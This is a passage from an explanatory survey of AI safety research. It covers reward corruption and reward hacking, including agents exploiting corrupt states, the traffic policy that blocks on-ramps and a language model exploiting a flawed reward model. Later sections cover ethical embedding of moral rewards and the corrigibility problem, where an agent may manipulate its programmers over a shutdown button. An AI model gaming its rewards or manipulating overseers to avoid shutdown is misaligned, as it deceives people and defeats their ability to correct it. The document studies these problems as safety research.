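A designer usually knows something about where a reward signal is reliable, so Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are safe, such as the laboratory where engineers built the agent, and that at most q of the other n "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and good states are common. For any number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of at least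 ½.

Even then, an ordinary reinforcement learner can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, because it maximises the observed reward, which may be highest in a corrupt state. More surprisingly, an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward can have the same regret.

The proof needs only two corrupt states. Suppose there are 100 risky states, the lowest possible reward is 0.01, and the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. Once it has visited them all and noted the readings, it has nothing more to learn, so it settles in the state that its beliefs favour, say one with a reading of 1. In another world with the same readings, this state is really worth 0.01 and the state with the lowest reading is really worth 1. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so in the second it receives 0.01 per step forever instead of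 1, an average regret of 0.99.

This is a worst case, and an agent with an accurate prior could still do well on average if such worlds were rare. But even rare corrupt states can cause trouble, because an agent that searches for high readings will tend to find them, as the boat found its lagoon.

### Observing a reward from somewhere else

An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while in that state, so the robot's only evidence about the shower comes from a sensor that the shower has broken. With *decoupled feedback*, an agent in state s receives a reading for a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues suggest careful human evaluations and stories about how people behave as sources of such feedback. To a lesser extent, they also suggest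 the human's actions in an assistance game, which give information only about states within easy reach.

The smallest example has two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, which here means that any reading the agent takes while in that state may be false.

| Feedback | Readings taken in A | Readings taken in B | True rewards of A and B that remain possible |
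|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A = 0 | B = 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | 0 and 1 |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can't tell which of the two readings is false. With decoupled feedback, it can work out both true rewards, because any other pair would mean that the readings in both states were false, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt.

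The general theorem assumes that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can travel between any two states, and that it can observe each state's reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states. Under these conditions, some policy learns the whole true reward function in finite expected time. A reading from a safe state is always correct. Among 2q + 1 readings from different states, at most q are false, so at least q + 1 give the true reward, and the agent can identify it by majority vote. For example, if three states are corrupt, seven observation points are enough. The agent can collect all the readings it needs by moving at random.

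A finite time can still be very long. The proof bounds the expected time by 4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³, where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states and D is the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart. For 100 states, four actions and D = 10, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps.

Once the agent knows the true reward function, it faces an ordinary learning problem, and some algorithms for it have total regret that grows roughly with the square root of time. Learning the reward function first adds only a fixed amount of regret, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Everitt and colleagues show that the average regret also shrinks towards zero for an agent that maximises expected true reward. If its total regret kept growing in proportion to time in some world it considered possible, exploring first and optimising afterwards would eventually have lower expected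 regret under the agent's own beliefs, so the agent would not be maximising expected true reward.

The same agent can therefore have nearly the worst possible regret with one kind of evidence and average regret that approaches zero with another. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the theorem's condition only if there is no corruption at all, because the agent observes each state's reward only from that state. The condition suits broken sensors better than mistaken people. If the robot's owner wrongly believes that it should stand in the shower, she will give the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote will also be wrong.

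*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) applies a mirror argument to a learner that sees a free but possibly biased proxy and can pay to verify the outcome of a task. Suppose two worlds produce the same observations but opposite outcomes, and the best policy scores 0.9 out of 1 in each. In at least one of these worlds, a learner that never verifies has at least an even chance of ending with a regret of 0.4 or more, however much proxy data it collects.

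Verifying a small share of answers can compensate for a flawed reward model. Wang fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic, using a reward model with an exploitable flaw. Training on that reward model alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 32%. When Wang verified 5% of the answers and used the results to correct the estimated rewards for the rest, accuracy reached 98%, the same as with full verification.

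### Choosing at random among good options

An agent without a second source of evidence can still reduce its regret by optimising less hard. *Quantilisation*, proposed by Jessica Taylor, means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the one that looks best. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

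Everitt and colleagues prove a bound for the easy worlds described above. With N states, of which at most q are corrupt, and a threshold of δ = 1 − √(q/N), the average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

For 100 states with one corrupt, the threshold is 0.9 and the bound is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Because good states are common, the worst case in the proof has ten states above the threshold, one of them corrupt and worthless. The agent then has a 90% chance of a reward of at least 0.9, so its average reward is at least 0.81.

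If the threshold were 0.5, about 50 states would qualify and the corrupt one would hardly matter, but the guaranteed reward would be only 0.5 × 49/50 = 0.49. If it were 0.99, perhaps only one state would qualify, and it could be the corrupt one. With two corrupt states, the best threshold gives a regret of at most 0.26, whereas the two agents that pick a single state can have a regret of 0.99.

Randomness helps because the corrupt states tend to be where a maximiser goes, and it would be useless if they were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compare using randomness to shuffling a list before sorting it with Quicksort, which is fast on most lists but slow on a few.

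The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Common methods that add randomness to the choice of action end up in the corrupt state nearly all the time. A quantiliser with a threshold of ½ or less chooses between the two states and avoids the corrupt one half the time.

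The experiments used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. Everitt and colleagues compared quantilisers with Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

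| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, with an average *observed* reward of 0.92. Choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would earn 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The quantilisers came close to these values with two or four goals but fell short with one, especially at the higher thresholds. Their results also varied widely between runs, because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays there. The theorem doesn't cover these grids, because most of the tiles are poor.

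For the many real tasks in which an agent can't earn much reward by standing still, Everitt and colleagues define a quantiliser that samples among policies. Each policy must draw its reward from a different set of states, because otherwise the agent might only be choosing between routes to the same corrupt state. The bound becomes weak if the agent has to spend much of its time travelling between rewards, and the procedure is impractical for large problems because it requires estimating the value of every policy. Still, they expect the idea would have helped in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantiliser could probably have given up that extra score and chosen from a large range of winning policies.

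### Proxies that never mislead

The observed reward in these models is a proxy for the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* examines whether any imperfect proxy is safe to optimise without such precautions. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the two rewards are unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value.

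In the example of the three-room cleaning robot, a proxy of 1 per room is safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. The true rewards range from 1 for the attic to 2 for the kitchen. Suppose the robot can clean each room with any probability, and it becomes 0.3 more likely to clean the attic and 0.2 less likely to clean the kitchen. The proxy value rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, while the true value changes by 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1.

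The paper's main theorem extends this to every finite MDP. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, and value increases in different directions under the true and proxy rewards, some small change to a policy will raise its value under one and lower it under the other. The only exceptions are a reward that ranks all policies exactly as the true one does and one that gives them all the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid this, because these can still vary in every direction.

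A finite list of policies allows more unhackable proxies, as the example of the robot that cleans whole rooms shows. The paper proves that every finite list has a useful unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward, but the theorem needed a small correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that it fails if the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. Any reward that isn't constant then ranks the policies in order along the line or in reverse, so a proxy's ranking must either match the true reward's or reverse it.

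The 2026 paper also extends the idea to agents that have the right reward but the wrong transition probabilities. With a large enough set of policies, a faulty world model will almost inevitably rank some policy above one that is better in reality. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps less here, because the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe world model.

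These results show that misleading comparisons exist, but they don't show that an agent will act on them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* concedes that its definition may be too strict. Under that definition, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy.

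### Proxies that work for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that better matches how designers choose proxies. A designer usually has some ordinary behaviour in mind, which a *base policy* represents. The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that this policy visits, but the two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

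One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of human-driven cars. The true aim is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. A policy trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Their theorem says how much a policy can gain from the proxy while staying close to familiar behaviour. Measure the gains in true and proxy reward over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

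true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The quantity χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. If μ(s, a) and μ₀(s, a) are the discounted shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend in state s taking action a, then

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1, summing over states and actions

Suppose r = 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) = 0.6. A policy with χ² = 0.25 has a penalty of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If its proxy gain is 0.4, its true gain is at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Suppose instead that blocked ramps take up one ten-thousandth of the base policy's time and half of the new policy's. Then χ² is about 2,500 and the penalty is about 30, so the theorem guarantees no true gain unless the proxy rises by more than 30 standard deviations. If the base policy never blocks a ramp, the theorem doesn't apply.

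Developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise departures from a base model, but they use a different measure, the KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares. In the ramp example it is only about 3.9. They also compare the policies' actions rather than the situations those actions lead to. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. In a simulation of diabetes care, however, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy in its actions but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no form of penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

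The paper tested the penalties in five environments. The table compares the standard penalty with the paper's own by median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and each column has its own scale.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
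| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The unpenalised proxy did worse than the base policy every time, and the χ² penalty did better. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty still missed most of the possible improvement, perhaps because the best lockdown policies differ greatly from the base policy. The table shows each penalty at its best strength. The theorem gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires r, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward has to estimate.

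Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ask for the policy that does best under the worst true reward with correlation r. They solve for that reward exactly, which gives a tighter bound:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

In the example with χ² = 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.4, the tighter bound guarantees a true gain of 0.32 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.14, compared with 0.125 with the earlier bound. With a proxy gain of 0.5, the guarantee rises from 0.25 to 0.4. Both bounds are positive only if the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), which is 0.3 here, so the tighter bound guarantees larger improvements but doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method.

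Designers can also use feedback to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a policy optimal for the repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The repaired proxy is therefore not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense.

### How far to push a proxy

Several recent theorems relate the damage from a proxy reward to how capable the agent is or how hard it optimises. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) adapts an economic model in which an employer measures only some aspects of employees' work. Under five axioms, any optimised agent puts too little effort into the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. The result can range from sloppy work to a disaster, depending on what those qualities are.

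In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) focus on disasters. Their agent knows exactly which outcomes it can bring about and chooses the one with the highest proxy reward. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be safe.

In the simplest case, outcomes fall into many groups, and circumstances decide which group is attainable. The designer doesn't know which group the agent will face, so the proxy's top-ranked outcome has to be safe in most of them. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits for a million groups. An agent that acts at random can be much safer than this one, because it is rarely competent enough to bring about anything extreme.

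A few million bits fit in a small file, so the threat depends on how rare and unpredictable safe outcomes are. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative. The theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the designer generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not between them, though people seem to generalise more than this.

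Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. If the agent's policy must stay close enough to the best uninformed behaviour, even a proxy with very little information can improve on that behaviour. The result requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, and the proof establishes only that a suitable proxy and a suitable amount of optimisation exist.

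*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that developers can find by trial how strongly to favour the proxy reward. For a broad class of methods that control this with a single setting, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as the setting increases. A developer who gradually raises the setting and sees the true reward climb and then fall can stop there, because it won't climb again. But to see the fall, the developer needs a separate measure of the true reward.

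## Building moral values into the reward: ethical embedding

Even when a moral value such as civility is already expressed as a reward, the designer still has to combine it with the reward for the agent's task. The agent will behave badly whenever bad behaviour earns more in total. For example, a robot sent to buy something should never steal it, however much time theft would save.

In 2021, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to calculate a weight for the moral reward that rules this out. The procedure, which they call *ethical embedding*, changes the environment's rewards without modifying the agent, so in principle it works for any agent that learns to maximise reward.

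### Three rewards

A multi-objective MDP is an MDP with several reward functions, so each policy has several values, one per reward. Ethical embedding uses three:

- the individual reward R₀, for the agent's own task;
- the normative reward R_N, which is zero or negative and punishes breaking a moral rule;
- the evaluative reward R_E, which is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions.

V₀, V_N and V_E denote the corresponding values. A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher V_N or a higher V_E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest V₀ among the ethical policies. Under this demanding standard, a policy that breaks one rule to save an hour is unethical, and so is a policy that breaks no rules but passes up a good deed.

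The agent never sees the three rewards separately. It receives the single reward

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

and the designer's problem is to find an ethical weight w for which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

### Why a large enough weight exists

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that such a weight exists whenever at least one ethical policy does. Let π be an ethical-optimal policy, ρ any unethical one, and M = V_N + V_E the moral total of a policy. Since π has the highest possible value on both moral rewards and ρ falls short on at least one, M(π) is greater than M(ρ). The unethical policy may still earn more individual reward, but π beats it if

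w > (V₀(ρ) − V₀(π)) / (M(π) − M(ρ))

A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and with any weight above it, some ethical policy scores higher than every unethical one. The ethical policies all have the same moral total, so the highest-scoring one is the one with the most individual reward, which makes it ethical-optimal. The result also holds for randomised policies, because a randomised policy is optimal only if it mixes actions that are themselves optimal.

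Take three policies:

| Policy | Individual value | Moral total | Weight needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule badly | 10 | −4 | 1 |
| Break it slightly | 9 | −1 | 3 |
| Keep it | 6 | 0 | – |

The weight on moral reward must exceed 3 because the minor offence gains 3 units of individual reward for each unit of moral reward it loses. The serious offence gains only 1. With a weight of 2, the serious offence scores 2, the minor offence 7 and compliance 6, so the agent commits the minor offence.

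The proof requires a finite number of policies. Suppose keeping the rule is worth (6, 0) and there are infinitely many other policies, worth (6 + 1/n, −1/n²) for n = 1, 2, 3, .... Keeping the rule scores higher than the nth policy only if the weight on the second component is greater than n, so no single weight makes it score higher than all of them.

### Finding the weight

Even a small MDP has far too many policies to compare one by one. The 2021 algorithm therefore works in three steps:

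1. It computes the *partial convex hull*, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one positive weight. All three policies in the table belong to it. A policy worth (7, −0.5) would not, because one of the three scores higher at every weight, although none of them beats it on both values.
2. It picks out the policies on the hull with the highest moral total. If an ethical policy exists, these are the ethical-optimal ones.
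3. It finds a weight at which these policies beat the rest of the hull from every state.

The first step requires most of the computation. The standard method, Convex Hull Value Iteration, takes roughly n log n times as long as ordinary planning, where n is the number of policies on the hull.

### The public civility game

The 2021 paper tries this on a small grid where two agents walk to their destinations. Garbage blocks the left agent's path. The agent can throw the garbage out of the way, possibly at the other agent, or push it to a bin. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Throwing garbage at the other agent has a normative reward of −10, and putting it in the bin has an evaluative reward of 10.

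Three policies lie on the partial hull:

| Policy | V₀ | V_N | V_E | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage anywhere | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Throw it, but not at the other agent | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Solving 0.59 + 2.4w > 2.27 gives the last threshold, w > 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight w to 0.71 and used Q-learning to train an agent, and the agent learned to take the garbage to the bin on its way.

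At that weight, binning the garbage scores only about 0.02 (roughly 1%) more than throwing it aside. An exact optimiser will still bin the garbage, but a learner with small errors in its value estimates might not. A weight of 2 would widen the gap to about 3.

The required weight also depends on how much the agent discounts the future. The values in the table fit a discount factor of 0.7 and journeys with three, four and five steps, each with a reward of −1, before the agent arrives. Each improvement in ethical behaviour therefore delays arrival by one step. Repeating the calculation for other discount factors gives a threshold of 2(1 − γ) + 0.1. An agent with γ = 0.6 would need a weight above 0.9. With a weight of 0.71, it would spare the other agent but leave the garbage out of the bin. The theorem therefore covers any learner that finds an optimal policy for the discount factor the designer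 assumed, but not every competent learner.

### Several agents and a donation box

With several learners, what is best for one can depend on what the others do. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, avoid this problem by looking for *dominant* policies, which are best for an agent whatever the others do. They prove that if each agent has a policy that is dominant for both moral rewards and, among ethical policies, dominant for its own task, then some ethical weight makes these policies dominant for the combined reward. Each agent can then learn to behave ethically without predicting the others.

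To find the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first plan for one agent at a time, giving the moral rewards strict priority and holding the other agents to an arbitrary policy, such as standing still. This gives each agent a reference policy. They then run the single-agent algorithm for each agent, with the others held to their reference policies, and keep the largest weight. That weight is large enough when everyone else behaves well, but the method has to assume that no agent needs a larger one when others behave badly. They have in mind duties that a few agents can fulfil for everybody, such as rescuing a child from a pond.

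In their test, two agents gather apples on a four-by-three grid. Each needs ten apples to survive. Apples grow on three cells, and if both agents step onto the same cell, the more efficient agent always gets the apple. A donation box lets either agent give or take apples. The rewards are:

- individual: −1 per step with fewer than ten apples, +1 for gathering an apple and −1 for giving one away;
- normative: −1 for taking from the box with ten apples or more;
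- evaluative: +0.7 for donating with more than ten apples, if the box has room.

Donating can increase an agent's total reward only if 0.7w exceeds the reward of 1 that the agent gives up, so the weight w must be at least 1.43. The computed weights are higher, perhaps because donating also takes a step that the agent could have used to gather. With a box that holds five apples, the efficient agent needs a weight of 1.6 and the other agent needs 2.6, so both get 2.6.

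The agents trained for 60,000 episodes. The table gives averages over 50 test runs of 400 steps.

| Donation box | Weight | Apples, weaker agent | Apples, stronger agent | Runs in which both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No moral rewards | – | 8.5 | 34.5 | 40% |
| Holds 1 | 2.2 | 15.5 | 27.5 | 100% |
| Holds 5 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 21.4 | 100% |
| Holds 15 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 14.6 | 100% |

The stronger agent secured its own ten apples before it began to donate. The weaker one took apples from the box until it had enough, and then sometimes donated too. A larger box made the final shares more equal, though even a box that held only one apple kept both agents alive.

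Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also gave agents the moral and individual rewards separately, using an algorithm that ranks one above the other. When the agents ranked the moral reward first, both survived, though the stronger agent ended with about five fewer apples than under the combined reward. When they ranked the individual reward first, only the stronger agent survived. The main argument for combining the rewards beforehand is that a designer who doesn't control which algorithm other people's agents use can't control the ranking either.

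### When no policy is best on both counts

The theorems assume that some policy has both the highest V_N and the highest V_E. This assumption fails whenever breaking a rule makes more good deeds possible. Suppose a robot can steal a box of medicine, with a normative reward of −10, and give it to three sick people, with an evaluative reward of 4 each. Never stealing is best for V_N and stealing is best for V_E, so no policy is ethical in the required sense. Ignoring discounting, theft has a moral total of +2, so raising the ethical weight makes the robot more likely to steal.

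The apple game has the same flaw, at least under the paper's rules. An agent with eleven apples can donate one, take it back and donate it again. Taking it back breaks the norm, but each new donation counts as praiseworthy, so the policy with the highest V_E breaks the norm repeatedly. The paper's informal argument that an ethical policy exists does not cover this case.

The trained agents had no reason to exploit the loophole, because the penalty of 1 for taking an apple is larger than the reward of 0.7 for returning it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say that any other positive reward for donating, such as 2.34, would lead to the same ethical behaviour, since their method adjusts the weight to the scale of the rewards. But with 2.34 and their discount factor of 0.8, taking an apple and putting it back earns a total moral reward of −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87. At a weight of 2, this outweighs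 what the agent loses individually by donating, so an agent with nothing to gather would do better to pass one apple back and forth than to stand still. The vacuum robot that dumps its dirt to clean it again has the same incentive. A designer who noticed the loophole could remove it by making the box refuse agents with ten apples.

### Larger games

Exact planning limits these methods to small worlds. Counting every apple gives the apple game more than five million states, so the 2023 paper records only whether an agent has none, too few, exactly enough or a surplus, and groups the contents of the box similarly. This leaves 18,432 states. Computing a weight took an hour, and training the agents took a day per environment.

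Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues turned to approximation in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that handles a gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, in which each agent sees only part of the world.

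Neural networks first learn a reference policy for all the agents, with the moral reward taking strict priority over the individual one. A second algorithm then uses binary search to look for the lowest weight on the moral reward at which this behaviour is also optimal for the combined reward. In the resulting environments, the agents learned to help one another so that the whole population survived.

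The proof does not carry over to this larger scale. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume that a sufficient weight exists, and they acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. For a perfect optimiser, every weight above the threshold works equally well, but they found that too large a weight can stop neural-network agents from learning their own tasks.

### Several moral values in order

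People usually have more than one moral value and care about some more than others. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends ethical embedding to a ranked list of values and treats the agent's own task as one more moral value, achievement. An earlier workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023), sets out the method and requires that achievement never come first, on the principle that the end doesn't justify the means.

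Each moral value has its own reward, positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The values are ranked, and the agent compares policies on the top value first, using the next one only to break ties. If safety ranks above comfort, no gain in comfort makes up for any loss of safety. A finite MDP always has a policy that is best under such a ranking, so this version doesn't need a single policy that is best on every value. If the designers of the apple game had ranked the norm above the reward for donating, passing an apple back and forth would no longer have counted as ethical.

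The main theorem says that some set of positive weights reproduces any such ranking. With two moral values, the proof is the same as before, since a large enough weight on the first makes up for anything a policy could gain on the second. With more, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues combine the lower-ranked values into one reward and repeat the argument. Their proof needs a small repair at this point. Suppose three policies have these values for safety, comfort and speed, in order of rank:

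| Policy | Safety | Comfort | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 |

If safety is left out, C is the best policy, and equal weights on comfort and speed correctly select it. But with equal weights, B scores higher than A, the safe policy that the ranking puts first. The argument works if the lower weights are chosen by comparing only policies that tie on the higher values. In this example, comfort then needs a weight above 10. If it is 11, safety needs a weight above 1,089 to stop C from scoring highest. The theorem is therefore true, but the weights can grow quickly when the list of values is long.

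To find the weights, the algorithm computes the partial convex hull, sorts the policies on it by the ranking and takes the first as the ethical policy. A linear programme then searches for weights that make this policy score higher than all the others by a small margin. It fixes the weight on achievement at 1 and minimises the ethical policy's total reward, because the researchers assume that providing rewards takes resources.

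The example is a car on a grid with pedestrians and bumpy patches. The car gets 14 for reaching its destination, −1 for each step before that, and −10 for hitting a pedestrian or driving over a bump. The pedestrians choose their routes partly at random. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement. Of the 14 policies on the hull, the ethical one reaches the destination without hitting anyone or crossing a bump, and has an achievement value of 6. A policy that maximized only achievement would get 10, but it would lose 20 on either safety or comfort and 7.5 on the other. The computed weights are 0.55 for safety, 0.75 for comfort and 1 for achievement, and a Q-learning agent trained with them learned the ethical policy.

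Safety ranks first but has the lowest weight, which is possible because one policy is perfect on both safety and comfort, so the car never has to choose between them. The weights only have to ensure that the car can't increase its total reward by violating a value, and they don't indicate which moral value matters more. The linear programme also isn't designed to find the smallest possible weights. The ethical policy scores zero on safety and comfort, so its total reward is 6 whatever their weights are, and lower weights bring no advantage. The 2026 paper reports that the ethical behaviour does change with the ranking.

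The workshop paper measures the cost of adding moral values in an artificial grid with one dimension per objective. With seven cells along each dimension, the average times were:

| Objectives | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

The grid grows sevenfold with each added objective, which explains part of the increase, but the time grows faster, by factors of about 8, 14 and 25. Computing the convex hull takes nearly all of the time. The other two steps together take about a hundredth of a second even with seven objectives. If people change their minds about the ranking, the hull stays the same and doesn't need to be recomputed.

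### Averages, risks and rules

The theorems concern expected values, so they don't guarantee that the agent will behave well in every episode. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10 has the same normative value as a certain penalty of 1. If the world is random enough that every policy sometimes breaks a rule, the "ethical" policy is the one with the smallest expected penalty. Discounting adds a further distortion, because an agent that can't avoid breaking a rule does better to put it off. With γ = 0.7, a penalty of 10 that is ten steps away counts as only 0.28.

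Strict priority is also awkward when risks are tiny but never zero. Suppose a car gains 10 by driving instead of staying parked, and each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident with a penalty of 10. The ethical policy is to stay parked, and the algorithm will achieve this by finding a weight above a million. The toy car avoids the problem only because its grid contains a completely safe route. Some researchers let the agent accept a small loss on the top objective to do much better on the next. As Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out, such an agent can no longer learn from a single combined reward.

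Others treat moral rules as constraints. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz proposed in 2017 that an agent should maximise a learned reward while obeying norms written in logic. Related work on safety uses "shields" to protect an agent and the people around it from unsafe actions. A constraint that blocks an action applies in every episode, whatever reward the action would bring, whereas a penalty only makes the action unattractive on average. But forbidding harmful actions gives an agent no reason to do praiseworthy ones. For example, a shield could stop an agent from throwing garbage at someone, but the agent would still need a reward for putting the garbage in the bin.

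All these methods depend on someone specifying the moral content correctly. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues warn that if a designer supplies the wrong ethical rewards, agents will pursue them as if they were right, and they recommend that an expert in ethics oversee any real application. If the designer of the civility game had forgotten the reward for using the bin, the algorithm would have returned a weight just above 0.24, and an agent that leaves its garbage on the ground would have counted as value-aligned under the theorem.

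## Agents constructed to accept shutdown and correction

The robot in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain what its owner wants, so it can stop deferring once it has learned enough or if its model is wrong. Carey wanted a switch that would still work in those cases. One approach is to make accepting shutdown part of the agent's goal, whatever else the goal contains.

### Five requirements

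*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. It should let them change it or switch it off, and it should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any agents it builds should be corrigible too.

They then reduce this to a problem about one button. The programmers have a utility function U_N, a first attempt at scoring everything the agent might bring about, which may be wrong. A second function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them so that the agent

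1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent the press;
3. has no incentive to cause the press;
4. builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise maximises U_N.

Adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button doesn't solve the problem, because the agent would still gain from any kind of deception that the penalty's definition missed, and so would have a reason to look for one. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element.

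A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 if it keeps running, and there is a 30% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can manipulate them to lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 50%, but doing either reduces its reward for running to 9. It will lower the chance if the shutdown reward is less than 5.5 and raise it if the shutdown reward is more than 12.5. The less reward the agent loses by manipulating the programmers, the closer the shutdown reward has to be to 10 to prevent manipulation.

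### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. The AI can still misbehave if it first gains control of the explosives or the guard, so Armstrong wanted to make it indifferent to the explosion. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the payment for shutdown depends on the agent's earlier action a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does

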